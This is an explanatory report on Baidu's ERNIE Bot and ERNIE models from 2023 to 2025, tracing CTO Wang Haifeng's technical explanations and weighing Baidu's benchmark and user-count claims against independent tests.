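# Wang Haifeng's public account of ERNIE Bot and the ERNIE models, 2023 to 2026

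## The launch of ERNIE Bot and Wang's explanation of how it worked, February to May 2023

ERNIE Bot (文心一言) is a chatbot that the Chinese search company Baidu launched on 16 March 2023 as a rival to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. It runs on ERNIE (文心), a family of AI models that Baidu began in 2019. Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer, led the team that built the chatbot and explained its technology in public. Robin Li, the chief executive, did most of the promotion. News reports often attributed both men's statements to "Baidu", although Li usually made the bolder claims in the spring of 2023.

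Wang had been at Baidu since 2010 and its chief technology officer since 2019. By January 2023 he also headed Baidu Research, the company's AI laboratory, according to an announcement on Tsinghua University's media page. In mid-February, *Baidu Names CTO Wang Haifeng as Head of Ernie Bot Project* (Liao, 2023) relayed a report by the Chinese technology site 36Kr that Wang now led the chatbot project. He shared the leadership with Wu Tian, who ran PaddlePaddle, the software platform for Baidu's models, and Wu Hua, a specialist in language processing. Employees told 36Kr that top management wanted a launch within a month. Wang kept direct control of the models until late 2025.

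A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, and it writes by adding one likely piece after another. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, the network predicts missing or following words in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each prediction. The resulting model can write fluently and reproduce many facts, but it doesn't consistently respond to questions with answers.

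Baidu had done this several times before ChatGPT appeared. It released the first ERNIE model in March 2019, according to an article on the Chinese investment site 扬帆创投. The name stands for "Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration", according to The China Project's *Baidu launches ChatGPT service but no one likes it*. It also refers to BERT, a 2018 Google model, because Bert and Ernie are friends in the children's programme *Sesame Street*. Wang's team built ERNIE Bot on both ERNIE and PLATO, a separate Baidu series for conversation. The largest published ERNIE model had 260 billion parameters and the largest PLATO model had 11 billion, but Baidu gave no figure for the chatbot. Zhao (2023), in *“文心一言”发布，国内厂商距离复现 ChatGPT 有多远？*, a research note from the broker Huaxi Securities, listed the number of parameters, data volume, energy use and response time as undisclosed. Huaxi was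 recommending Baidu's shares, so it had little reason to exaggerate the gaps in disclosure.

### The six techniques

At the launch, Wang named six techniques behind the chatbot. According to 扬帆创投, he said that all large language models of this kind use three of them (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and prompting), and that ERNIE and PLATO had already used them. He presented the other three, knowledge enhancement, retrieval enhancement and dialogue enhancement, as new developments of Baidu's existing strengths and as the reason the bot would keep improving.

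Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of requests paired with good answers, many of them written by people, so that the model learns to respond to requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then uses people's preferences to train it further. Zhao describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. The model produces several answers to one question, and a person ranks them from best to worst. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as the person would. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Prompting places instructions or examples before the user's question to steer the answer without changing the parameters. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights into Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan Large Language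 Model*, Wang said on a television programme later in 2023 that these methods bring the output into line with human norms, habits and values.

ERNIE is named for knowledge enhancement, which China Daily's *The Key Technologies of Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model* (2023) describes as the "internalization and externalization" of knowledge. This means the model trains on structured facts as well as running text, and can also draw on such facts when it answers. These facts are stored in a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements such as "Liu Cixin wrote *The Three-Body Problem*".

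The fullest list of the training data comes from a weak source, an English summary of a reposted Chinese article. In its account of Wang's explanation, Python Programming Learning Circle's *Baidu’s ERNIE Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) Launch* lists a knowledge graph of 550 billion facts, web pages numbering in the trillions, search and image queries in the billions, and voice calls running to hundreds of billions a day. The voice call figure is probably a slip, since it would mean more than a hundred calls a day for every person in China. According to Zhao, the training material for ERNIE 3.0, an earlier model in the family, included a little over 50 million facts from Baidu's graph, about one ten-thousandth of 550 billion. The larger number may well describe what Baidu owned, so it is unclear how much of the graph went into the chatbot.

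Wang conceded in the same talk that the model was still not fully trained, according to Python Programming Learning Circle. This fits a 36Kr report, cited by TechNode, that engineers kept training the chatbot right up to the press conference. Li admitted that the bot handled English less well than Chinese, and *Baidu's Share Price Tumbles As It Unveils AI-powered Ernie Bot* (Zou, 2023) partly attributes this to a shortage of training data.

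Dialogue enhancement was Wang's term for methods that help the model remember a conversation, interpret it and plan a reply. Early users disagreed about whether it worked. The Chinese video reviewer 差评君 (2023), in *Forced to take the field?*, tested the bot on an internal account borrowed within a day of the launch. ERNIE Bot raised a question about dolphins, but two messages later its replies no longer referred to them. When the reviewer asked it to play a kitten, it dropped the role by the second message. He concluded that the bot essentially could not hold a continuous dialogue. According to The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China’s answer to ChatGPT?* (2023), a user on the forum Zhihu reported a little later that earlier replies did carry over. Baidu may have improved the bot in between, or the two people may have tried different things. Zhao also counted long exchanges among the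 bot's shortcomings.

### Retrieval and the "China Compound Eye"

Of Wang's three enhancements, retrieval is the easiest to follow through a single question. At an electronics conference in Zhuhai that ran from 31 March to 2 April 2023, he showed ERNIE Bot answering questions about the "China Compound Eye", a radar for observing deep space. The news site 环球网's *百度CTO王海峰:文心一言落地水到渠成,带来三大产业机会* (2023) reports that the bot answered correctly and then wrote a news item that took in the latest research. It does not report what happened between question and answer. Retrieval systems in general, as a textbook chapter from Tsinghua University Press, *检索增强生成* ("retrieval-augmented generation"), describes them, would handle such a question like this:

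1. Beforehand, software cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another.
2. The user asks what the China Compound Eye is. The system turns the question into a vector as well and picks out the nearest passages, perhaps a news report on the radar and a page from the institute that runs it.
3. The system adds these passages to the model's input, next to the question.
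4. The model writes an answer that can rest on the passages as well as on what pre-training left in its parameters.

Baidu's search engine divides the work in a similar way. Baidu Geek Talk's *How Baidu Search Is Transforming Machine Question Answering with Large‑Scale AI Models* describes a "retriever" that finds pages and a "reader" that extracts the answer from them. This does not establish whether ERNIE Bot used the same components.

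Mistakes can enter at any point after the user asks the question. Insects also have compound eyes, so an imprecise search could return pages about insects. The right page may be out of date and describe planned antennas that the project later changed. Even when the model is given a good passage, it can mix it with older material from pre-training or add a plausible detail found in neither. This risk was greater for the news item than for the short answer, because a longer text may need more detail than a few passages supply. The basic procedure does not check the finished answer against the source.

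The radar question is not very strong evidence that retrieval worked, since the radar could have appeared in the model's pre-training data. Wang had a better example at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in late May. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Highlights Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model*, the bot listed ten scientific achievements that the organisers had announced at the forum's opening ceremony. No model trained months earlier could have learned this list. But Baidu chose the question and published the account of the answer.

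*ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot* (Feng, 2023), a test of both chatbots for the *South China Morning Post*, found ERNIE Bot better on current information because ChatGPT's data stopped in 2021. This supports Wang's account of what retrieval could do. Retrieval was not unique to Baidu, since Microsoft had already connected OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, although CGTN's *Baidu's ChatGPT-style bot completely self-developed* (2023) called the three enhancements "unique" in its report of a later broadcast. In the comparison that Python Programming Learning Circle summarises, ERNIE Bot and Bing's chatbot both answered factual questions about *The Three-Body Problem* correctly, while ChatGPT got the author's birthplace wrong. Access to a search engine would explain that result. Baidu's advantage was that it owned the largest search engine in China.

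### The launch and the first tests

Few of these details appeared in coverage of the 16 March launch. *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* (Feng and Pan, 2023) reported that Li spoke for about half an hour with slides and recordings of the bot. In the recordings, ERNIE Bot named a company, explained an idiom, made a poster and spotted that an arithmetic puzzle about chickens and rabbits had no solution. According to The China Project, Li attributed the lack of a live demonstration to "time constraints". A fund manager complained in *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) that "the demos did not look spontaneous". Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% and closed 6.4% down, a loss of about $3 billion in market value.

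The shares recovered the next day, after analysts at Citigroup and other brokerages had tried the bot and reviewed it favourably, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. Businesses submitted 30,000 applications for access within an hour of the event, according to TechNode. The fall and recovery in the share price are weak evidence of the model's quality, because investors were reacting first to a set of recordings and then to the opinions of a few invited guests.

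Li made the comparisons with OpenAI that drew attention. He said that ERNIE Bot was "close to ChatGPT or even ChatGPT-4", as Taylor quotes him, but conceded in the same speech that it was "not perfect yet". Soon afterwards he put the gap at "maybe two months at most", according to The China Project. In Zhuhai, Wang said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, had arrived "to a certain extent", but he was speaking of the whole field and did not rank ERNIE Bot within it.

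ChatGPT ran on either GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same week, and the results of early tests depended on which version was used. 差评君 chose GPT-4. He asked both bots whether a mother and father who marry are committing incest. GPT-4 explained that the two are not blood relatives, while ERNIE Bot recited the law on marriage between cousins. Asked to program the puzzle game 2048, ERNIE Bot produced code that, according to ChatGPT's review, was faulty and did not resemble the game. The reviewer concluded that GPT-4 had won in essentially every respect. The Zhihu user rated ERNIE Bot more favourably, giving it 65 points out of 100 and GPT-4 90, and thought it was better at mathematics than GPT-3.5.

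Baptista, writing for Reuters in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*, found that ERNIE Bot wrote good Chinese but made factual errors, which could be serious. In *Ernie vs ChatGPT on global leaders*, Baptista (2023) asked whether the German chancellor Olaf Scholz was a good leader, and ERNIE Bot praised him for strengthening relations with Russia. The full-scale war in Ukraine was then a year old, and Germany was arming Kyiv and had joined the sanctions on Moscow. A model that could draw on a knowledge graph and a search engine should have done better, and the answer counts against the accuracy that Wang claimed for these two enhancements.

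These tests were all small, with each tester choosing a few questions and judging the replies informally. The reporters for Reuters and the *South China Morning Post* also questioned ERNIE Bot in Chinese but ChatGPT in English. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models, allow firmer judgements. Benchmark comparisons came that summer with the next model, ERNIE 3.5. In March 2023, ERNIE Bot seems to have been clearly behind GPT-4 and, in Chinese, close to GPT-3.5 on some tasks.

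Wang and his critics also disagreed about how long Baidu had spent developing the chatbot. In Zhuhai, Wang called it the natural result of years of work and said Baidu's serious work on pre-trained models began in 2019. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Taipei Times that OpenAI had probably spent as long on testing GPT-4 alone as Baidu had on building ERNIE Bot. Ilaria Carrozza of the Peace Research Institute Oslo told The China Project that Baidu had tried to fine-tune in a few months what had taken OpenAI much longer. Both accounts can be true, because the underlying models were years old but Baidu rushed to turn them into a chatbot. More fine-tuning might have reduced the weaknesses that testers found in following a question or staying in a role.

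Wang later compared the launch to Liu Changchun's appearance as the lone Chinese sprinter at the 1932 Olympics. China won its first gold medal 52 years after that, and Wang hoped to make the equivalent progress in 52 weeks, Baidu Tech Salon reports. By late May, according to Baidu's account of his forum speech, "inference performance", the efficiency with which a finished model produces answers, had risen nearly tenfold within a month, making the bot cheaper or faster to run. The account gives no unit or starting point for that figure.

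### "Completely developed by ourselves"

A week after the launch, users began to ask how much of ERNIE Bot was Baidu's own, because of the pictures it drew. When asked in Chinese for the country Turkey, it drew a turkey, and when asked for a crane that lifts loads, it drew the bird. Feng's *Chinese search giant Baidu defends AI research capabilities* (2023) points out that the Chinese words in each pair are completely different, so the confusion exists only in English. Another user typed a phrase that is meaningless in Chinese but translates word for word as "one can bean", and got a picture of a can of beans, according to TechNode's *Baidu denies claims its ERNIE Bot tool is piggybacking* (2023). The art influencer Liu Dake asked whether Baidu was just translating prompts into English and sending them to a foreign image generator such as Stable Diffusion.

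Baidu responded on the social network Weibo on 23 March. It said that ERNIE Bot was entirely its own, that the pictures came from its ERNIE-ViLG model, and that it had used public data from the global internet for training. By then it had also fixed the results for some of the prompts, and "Turkey" now produced a picture of a hot-air balloon.

The pictures are good evidence that English was involved at some stage, but much weaker evidence that Baidu used a foreign image generator. Baidu could have translated the prompts into English before passing them to ERNIE-ViLG. Or it could have trained ERNIE-ViLG on web pictures whose English captions had been machine-translated into Chinese, so that the training data already confused the bird with the country. Baidu's remark about global data is consistent with this second explanation, although the company did not offer it. ERNIE-ViLG certainly existed,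 and The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* describes it as Baidu's counterpart to the Western generators, with particular strength in Chinese. The repairs don't show which explanation is right, because Baidu could have made them in any of these cases.

Wang addressed the question on 15 April on a programme of the state broadcaster China Media Group, saying that ERNIE Bot "was completely developed by ourselves", according to CGTN. He added that Baidu had patented some of the technology, described some in papers and made some available to the public. The papers are good evidence for his claim because they show that Baidu was training its own large language and image models well before ChatGPT, but they cover those earlier models and not the chatbot. Wang had also described half of ERNIE Bot's methods as common to all such systems, so "completely" cannot apply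 to the methods. If he meant that Baidu designed and trained its own models, the evidence favours him, and Liu's pictures do not refute the claim.

### Five levels of defence

In the same broadcast, Wang said Baidu had built what CGTN paraphrased as "five levels of defense" into the chatbot, covering stages from data collection and processing through model training to final use. He also mentioned a data management committee that the company had set up in 2021 to improve its rules. CGTN's report does not list the five levels or cite test results, failure rates or a technical document that would let an outsider check how well they worked. No such publication by Baidu has been found.

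The journalists' tests give a partial view of the last stage. For *Baidu's Ernie writes poems but says it has insufficient information on Xi*, Baptista (2023) asked about President Xi Jinping, the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and the bot mostly replied that it had not learned how to answer. It proposed a change of subject more than a dozen times, and it responded the same way to similar questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Some control over sensitive topics was certainly at work, but an outside tester cannot tell whether a refusal comes from filtered training data, fine-tuning or a separate program that screens the conversation. Whatever controls existed did not stop the false praise of Scholz. Baidu limited the chatbot to invited users and business customers until 31 August 2023. DW's *Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots* (2023)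 reports that Baidu then opened ERNIE Bot to the public with government approval.

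## ERNIE 3.5, public release and ERNIE 4.0: the comparisons with ChatGPT and GPT-4, June 2023 to the end of 2024

In June 2023, three months after the chatbot's launch, Baidu replaced the model behind ERNIE Bot with ERNIE 3.5. Wang said in the company's statement that the new model brought "broad enhancements in efficacy, functionality, and performance", according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5*. He said the gains already showed in creative writing, question answering, reasoning and code.

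### What was new in ERNIE 3.5

The main new technique was knowledge-point enhancement, which built on the retrieval and knowledge enhancement that Wang had described in March. The Decoder's *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5* explains that the system identifies the pieces of knowledge a query needs, uses them to find answers, and generates further prompts for the model. Suppose a user asks whether the author of *The Three-Body Problem* was born in the same province as the writer Lu Xun. A search for the whole question may find no page that answers it. A system that splits the question into two knowledge points can look up each writer's birthplace and give the model both facts to compare. China Daily reports that Baidu applied the technique to the model's output as well as its input, but doesn't explain how the output stage worked.

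Wang gave his fullest account of the changes in a speech at Tsinghua University on 21 September, which 环球网 paraphrases. He credited the gains in reasoning partly to specially built logic data and to "symbolic neural networks", a term that usually means networks combined with explicit rules. Such data typically pair a problem with a worked solution, so the model learns the steps as well as the result, but Wang gave no examples. His team had also divided supervised fine-tuning into several stages and built reward models that scored answers at several levels of detail.

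Baidu also introduced plugins, separate programs that the chatbot can use for tasks the model does badly or cannot do. The first were Baidu Search and a document reader. By August there were five, including tools for drawing charts, discussing pictures and turning text into video, and users could run three at once, according to AIwire's *Baidu Unveils Major ERNIE Bot Expansion at Wave Summit 2023* (2023), which reproduces a Baidu press release. IBTimes UK's *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests* notes that ChatGPT had offered plugins since March.

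Baidu's reported efficiency gains rose between June and August. Robin Li said in June that training performance had doubled since March and that inference performance had increased 17 times. The August press release put the gains at 3 times for training and over 30 times for inference, and Wang repeated these figures in September. The press release refers to throughput, the amount of work the hardware completes in a given time. Developers can raise it by processing many users' questions together, or by compressing the model so that each calculation uses fewer resources. A 30-fold gain makes each answer much cheaper to produce, but the user doesn't necessarily receive it 30 times sooner. Baidu had also rushed out the March version, which probably left some easy improvements to make.

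In the same press release, Baidu claimed a 1.6-fold increase in content quality, a 2.1-fold increase in "chain-of-thought" (step-by-step working) and an 8.3-fold expansion of knowledge, but didn't explain how it had measured any of these.

In September, Wang said that with equal amounts of training data and parameters, a model trained only on Chinese generates text better than a multilingual one but is weaker at understanding and logic. This is plausible, because the Chinese-only model gets more examples of Chinese idiom and style, while the multilingual model may gain from English writing on science and mathematics. But 环球网 gives no experiment, model size or score to support the claim. Testing it would require two models that differ only in the language of their training data. Comparing ERNIE with GPT-4 is not such a test, because they also differ in their data and training methods, and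 ERNIE can work in English.

### The tests behind "better than ChatGPT"

In the same speech, Wang said ERNIE Bot running on version 3.5 had surpassed ChatGPT in overall ability and was far ahead of other Chinese models. He cited several public evaluations, naming People's Data and Xinhuanet. He did not specify a version of ChatGPT, though Baidu had earlier claimed an overall win over GPT-3.5.

People's Data is a data company in the *People's Daily* group. No published copy of its test has been found, so the questions, scores and version of ChatGPT used are unknown.

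Xinhuanet is the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The closest matches are two evaluations by the Xinhua Institute, a think tank affiliated with the agency. Neither supports Wang's claim, though he may have meant another test. The first, *人工智能大模型体验报告* (2023) ("Large AI model experience report"), tested eight chatbots on 300 questions in late May, a month before Baidu announced ERNIE 3.5. Experts helped assess the answers, which received one to five points each. GPT-4 scored 1,246 out of 1,500, GPT-3.5 scored 1,148 and ERNIE Bot 1,112. ERNIE Bot beat GPT-3.5 only in the "IQ" category, which covered general knowledge, specialist subjects and logic.

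One task was to write a short essay about alcoholic drink (酒) without using that character. GPT-4 succeeded, but ERNIE Bot twice used the word 酒精 ("alcohol"), which contains the character, and GPT-3.5 broke the rule by mentioning a wine glass. GPT-3.5's four category scores add up to 1,163, not the reported 1,148, although this doesn't change the ranking. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu's Ernie Bot tops Chinese large language model rankings* notes that the institute acknowledged "a certain degree of subjectivity". unwire.hk (2023) reported that ERNIE Bot had come first in China and surpassed ChatGPT, and explained only further down that it had beaten GPT-3.5 in just the IQ category.

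The institute repeated the exercise in early August with 500 questions, eight Chinese models and no OpenAI model. In 新华社研究院中国企业发展研究中心's *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (2023), Spark, from the voice recognition company iFlytek, scored 1,013, ERNIE Bot scored 1,010, and two other models scored 983. University-educated people who could look things up scored 1,014. ERNIE Bot was near the top, but the scores were close, which is hard to reconcile with "far ahead". In another test that summer, by the Chinese evaluation group CLUE, the best Chinese model came from the security company Qihoo 360 and the second best from iFlytek. Both ranked below GPT-3.5.

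The best support for Wang comes from a test he did not name in the speech. A team under Shen Yang at Tsinghua's journalism school compared seven models on 20 measures, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Tsinghua University Report Ranks Baidu Wenxin Yiyan First*. ERNIE Bot scored 76.98% for the quality of its answers, second only to GPT-4 and well above GPT-3.5. It came first in understanding Chinese, with 92%, and tied with GPT-4 on safety. But these results come from Baidu's own summary, which leaves out most of the other models' scores.

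环球网's report of the speech also cites IDC on Baidu's position among Chinese companies. IDC, a market research firm, gave ERNIE 3.5 full marks on 7 of 12 indicators. ERNIE was the only model with full marks for its algorithm, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *IDC Report*. It also came first for industry coverage, which depends on how widely businesses use a model and is weak evidence of how well it answers. The count of full marks doesn't show how ERNIE scored on the other five indicators.

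Baidu's June announcement had relied on yet another test, by the state newspaper *China Science Daily*. The company said ERNIE 3.5 had surpassed "ChatGPT in comprehensive ability scores" and GPT-4 "in several Chinese capabilities", as NDTV quotes the statement. According to Coinspeaker's *Baidu Says Ernie 3.5 Outdid ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Key Metrics*, the newspaper used three benchmarks:

- AGIEval, which Microsoft researchers built from standardised exams for people
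- C-Eval, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects
- MMLU, a similar set in English

The testers used a "few-shot" method, placing a few solved examples before each question to show the model what kind of answer to give. Coinspeaker reports that ERNIE 3.5 outperformed ChatGPT on multiple test sets. The South China Morning Post also reports the claim but gives no scores.

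*中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* ("An evaluation of large language models in Chinese"; Jiang, Li and Miao, 2024) describes weaknesses in exam benchmarks. Past exam papers are easy to find online, so a model may have seen the questions in training and score higher than it deserves. Multiple-choice questions also don't test how well a model writes.

A vendor can give a misleading picture even when every result it cites is genuine, because it can wait for others to publish and then mention only the tests it did well in. If a weaker model has a one-in-five chance of winning each of ten independent comparisons, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of winning at least one. The vendor can also choose the language, the rival's version and the part of the results to report. Baidu's June statement compared ERNIE 3.5 with ChatGPT on overall scores, but with the stronger GPT-4 only on "several" abilities in Chinese.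 The evidence from 2023 suggests that ERNIE 3.5 was roughly level with GPT-3.5 in Chinese and possibly ahead, but it doesn't support a large lead over Chinese rivals.

### Public release and the number of users

Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after China's first rules for generative AI services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies had issued the rules, called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. They also prohibit content such as incitement to overthrow the state, and require providers to prevent discrimination and take steps to make answers more accurate.

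The measures, however, set no minimum score for accuracy and do not rank models. Approval allowed Baidu to offer the service but did not certify that the bot's answers were true or that it matched ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not officially offer in mainland China. Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the regulators approved a batch of services that month, including products from ByteDance and start-ups.

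ERNIE Bot answered 33.42 million questions on the first day, according to the report of Wang's September speech. Fortune reported that it passed one million users that day. A million users would have had to ask about 33 questions each, which seems high, so there were probably well over a million users or the two figures counted different things. The number of questions measures demand but not the quality of the answers.

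Fortune put the number of users at 45 million in mid-October. Wang announced 70 million on 9 November, according to 环球网, and 100 million in late December. TechNode points out that Baidu did not specify how many of the 100 million were active. A cumulative count can only go up, because it includes people who tried the bot once and never came back. These figures are good evidence that many people in China tried ERNIE Bot, but they don't show how many kept using it.

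### ERNIE 4.0

At Baidu's annual conference on 17 October 2023, Li introduced ERNIE 4.0 and said it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". He demonstrated the bot live, asking it about buying property, giving it mathematical problems and having it write a martial arts novel. This was more convincing than the recordings he had shown in March, but Li chose the tasks, and there were too few to show that ERNIE matched GPT-4 in every respect.

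In his figures, Wang compared ERNIE 4.0 with earlier versions of Baidu's technology, not with GPT-4. He said in Baidu's press release, which TheLostSwede (2023) reposted on the hardware site TechPowerUp, that the model's overall performance had improved by almost 30% since limited testing began in September. Baidu did not explain in the release what it had measured. Only invited users could try the model at first, so outsiders had little chance to check his claim.

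He gave more figures to the newspaper *Global Times* in November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to the report, carried by 环球网, the weekly effective training rate was above 98%, training was 3.6 times as efficient as in March, and inference had improved more than 50-fold. An effective training rate normally means the share of time in which the computers make progress on the model rather than recover from faults or restart. At 98%, they would lose a little over three hours a week. A high rate saves time and money when thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, because the failure of one chip can stop the rest, but it does not measure the quality of the model's answers.

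Wang came closer to describing quality when he said that logic had improved nearly three times as much as understanding, and memory more than twice as much. He gave the ratios between these gains but not the gains themselves. Logic would have improved by nearly 15% if understanding had improved by 5%, and by nearly 60% if understanding had improved by 20%.

Baidu followed ERNIE 4.0 with a faster version, ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, in June 2024.

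### Independent tests of ERNIE 4.0

The most detailed independent comparison came from the University of Hong Kong in January 2024. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models in Chinese with more than 1,700 questions and instructions. At least three people, all with a master's degree or higher, rated each open-ended answer on a seven-point scale. The subject exams used recent school papers and mostly unpublished university papers, so the questions were less likely to be in the models' training data. Nine professionals set the weight of each area. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

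| | ERNIE 4.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 (Alibaba) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language (40.56% of the total) | 80.03 | 82.59 | 75.22 | 80.60 | 72.96 |
| School and university subjects (32.22%) | 73.07 | 67.82 | 77.19 | 65.79 | 33.17 |
| Safety and responsibility (27.22%) | 68.25 | 67.25 | 64.64 | 59.00 | 62.72 |
| Overall | 74.58 | 73.66 | 72.97 | 69.95 | 57.35 |

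ERNIE 4.0 therefore came first overall, slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in November 2023. The lead is too small to mean much, and the researchers placed ERNIE, GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's model together in the top group. It also depends on the weights, since GPT-4 Turbo would win by about 0.3 points if general language counted for 60% and the other two areas for 20% each. ERNIE's lead came mainly from the subject exams, especially those from Chinese middle schools, where it answered 79% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 Turbo 71%. On the university questions, the gap was only two points.

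The detailed results partly support what Wang had said about his team's methods. ERNIE 4.0 tied for the highest score, 98.93, for remembering and continuing a two-turn conversation, although early testers had complained about this ability in March. It was one of only two models that could write classical *ci* poems, which must follow the pattern of a named tune. However, it scored 70.43, well below GPT-4's 77.93, in imagined everyday situations that called for practical advice and empathy.

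This is the best evidence that ERNIE 4.0 was competitive with GPT-4 in Chinese. It doesn't support Li's "in any respect" claim, because both versions of GPT-4 were ahead in general language. The researchers also warned that their results did not apply to English, where they thought the GPT models might do better.

In *人工智能的语言优势和不足* ("The linguistic strengths and weaknesses of AI"), Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4's Chinese language skills with those of students, then repeated the study with ERNIE 4.0. Both models knew more than the students about modern prose but less about classical poetry and prose. Both also scored below the students for emotion and creativity, though above the pass mark. ERNIE followed the conventions of good writing better than the students did, while GPT-4 was about level with them.

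SuperBench, a broader test in 2024, was less favourable to Baidu. A Tsinghua research centre and the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory compared 14 models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*. ERNIE was among the best Chinese models, but foreign models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 led in understanding meaning, writing code and following instructions. The researchers found "obvious gaps" between Chinese models and the best foreign ones in coding and in carrying out tasks in realistic settings. IDC named Baidu a leading vendor in all six of its coding categories, according to Gizmochina's *China's Baidu Dominates AI Market* (2024). Both findings can be true if IDC was comparing Baidu mainly with other Chinese companies.

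## ERNIE 4.5, X1 and X1.1: the comparisons with GPT-4.5, DeepSeek and GPT-5 in 2025

On 16 March 2025, two years to the day after ERNIE Bot's launch, Baidu released ERNIE 4.5, a general model, and ERNIE X1, its first reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It made both free for the chatbot's users.

Baidu was under pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had released a reasoning model, R1, in January. R1 performed about as well as the world's best chatbots but cost a fraction as much to develop, according to Fortune. ERNIE Bot had already lost ground at home to chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI, and after R1 appeared, Baidu added DeepSeek's model to its search engine. Lim (2025) reported in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* that the company had promised in February to make the chatbot free from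 1 April. Baidu then brought the date forward by two weeks.

ERNIE Bot had about 13 million monthly users in mid-2025 and DeepSeek's chatbot had about 100 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a survey of Chinese developers by a benchmarking company. Wang's December 2023 figure of 100 million users was a cumulative count.

### How the two models work

ERNIE 4.5 is multimodal, meaning one model handles text, images, audio and video. It is also a mixture of experts, a network in which some parts consist of many parallel blocks called "experts". For each token (a word or part of a word), a small component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The network then combines their results. One version has 300 billion parameters but uses only 47 billion of them, about 16%, for any one token. This reduces the computation needed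 for each answer, although the hardware still has to hold all 300 billion in memory.

Wang explained the design at a Baidu conference in Wuhan on 25 April. Baidu Tech Salon's *Inside Baidu’s Wenxin 4.5 Turbo & X1 Turbo*, a summary of the event, mentions "heterogeneous" experts, which usually means experts that differ in size or purpose, so that some can specialise in images and others in text. It says the multimodal techniques nearly doubled learning efficiency across text, images and video and improved multimodal understanding by over 30%, but does not name a test for either figure. After pre-training, the team ran a loop in which the model generated answers, received feedback on them and trained on the improved results. The aim was to reduce false statements and the cost of producing training data.

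X1 started from ERNIE 4.5 and went through further reinforcement learning, which for reasoning models usually rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. X1 can also use tools such as search and a code runner while it works. If asked whether a company's sales have grown faster than inflation, it could look up both sets of figures, search again for a missing year and calculate the answer. Baidu said it had trained these "chains of thought and action" end to end, so the training covered the choice of tools as well as the text. Glover (2025), in *Baidu’s New ERNIE X1 and 4.5 Models Are Escalating the US-China AI*, notes that the company gave little technical detail beyond such phrases.

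### The benchmark claims of March 2025

Shen reported in *Baidu launches new AI models, touts superiority to DeepSeek, OpenAI on benchmarks* that Baidu made its comparisons in a statement on WeChat. News coverage of the statement doesn't quote Wang, so these claims are the company's.

Baidu compared ERNIE 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4o on image tasks. ERNIE 4.5 averaged 77.77 and GPT-4o 73.92, according to Madan (2025), in *Baidu Releases ERNIE 4.5 & X1 Models Outperforming GPT-4.5 for 1%*. ERNIE had a large lead on MathVista, which sets mathematical problems with pictures, and on DocVQA, which tests question answering about documents. Glover reports that ERNIE scored below GPT-4o on one benchmark, MMMU, a set of college-level questions from many disciplines. Madan read the same chart as giving ERNIE a slight lead there, so the two scores were probably close.

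The text comparisons were with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's general model V3 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. The table shows what each benchmark tests alongside Glover's account of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | ERNIE 4.5's result, according to Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Knowledge and reasoning in 52 subjects, in Chinese | Ahead of all three rivals |
| CMMLU | Knowledge and reasoning about Chinese language and culture, in Chinese | Ahead of all three |
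| GSM8K | Primary-school mathematics in several steps | Ahead of all three |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | Ahead of all three |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult questions across many subjects | Behind GPT-4.5 |
| GPQA | 448 expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Behind GPT-4.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 challenging school-level mathematical problems | Behind GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek V3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | Behind GPT-4.5 |

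Two of the four wins were on Chinese exams, where an American model is at a disadvantage. A third was on GSM8K, where leading models already answered more than 90% of questions correctly, leaving little room for their scores to differ. GPT-4.5 won on the harder science, mathematics and programming tests. The comparison with DeepSeek V3 is more favourable to Baidu because, as Glover points out, V3 is also Chinese and still lost on many of the Chinese tests.

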